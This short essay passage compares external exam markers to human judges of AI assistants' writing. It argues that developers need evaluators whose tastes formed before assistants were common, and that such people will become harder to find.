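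Schools deal with a similar problem by sending exam papers to an outside examiner. She also learned about poetry from teachers, but not from the pupils' own, so she can tell whether the pupils have learned to read a poem or only to repeat what their teacher admires. A developer can still find judges like her among people who formed their tastes before assistants were common. Finding them will be harder in thirty years, when most adults will have grown up reading what assistants write.
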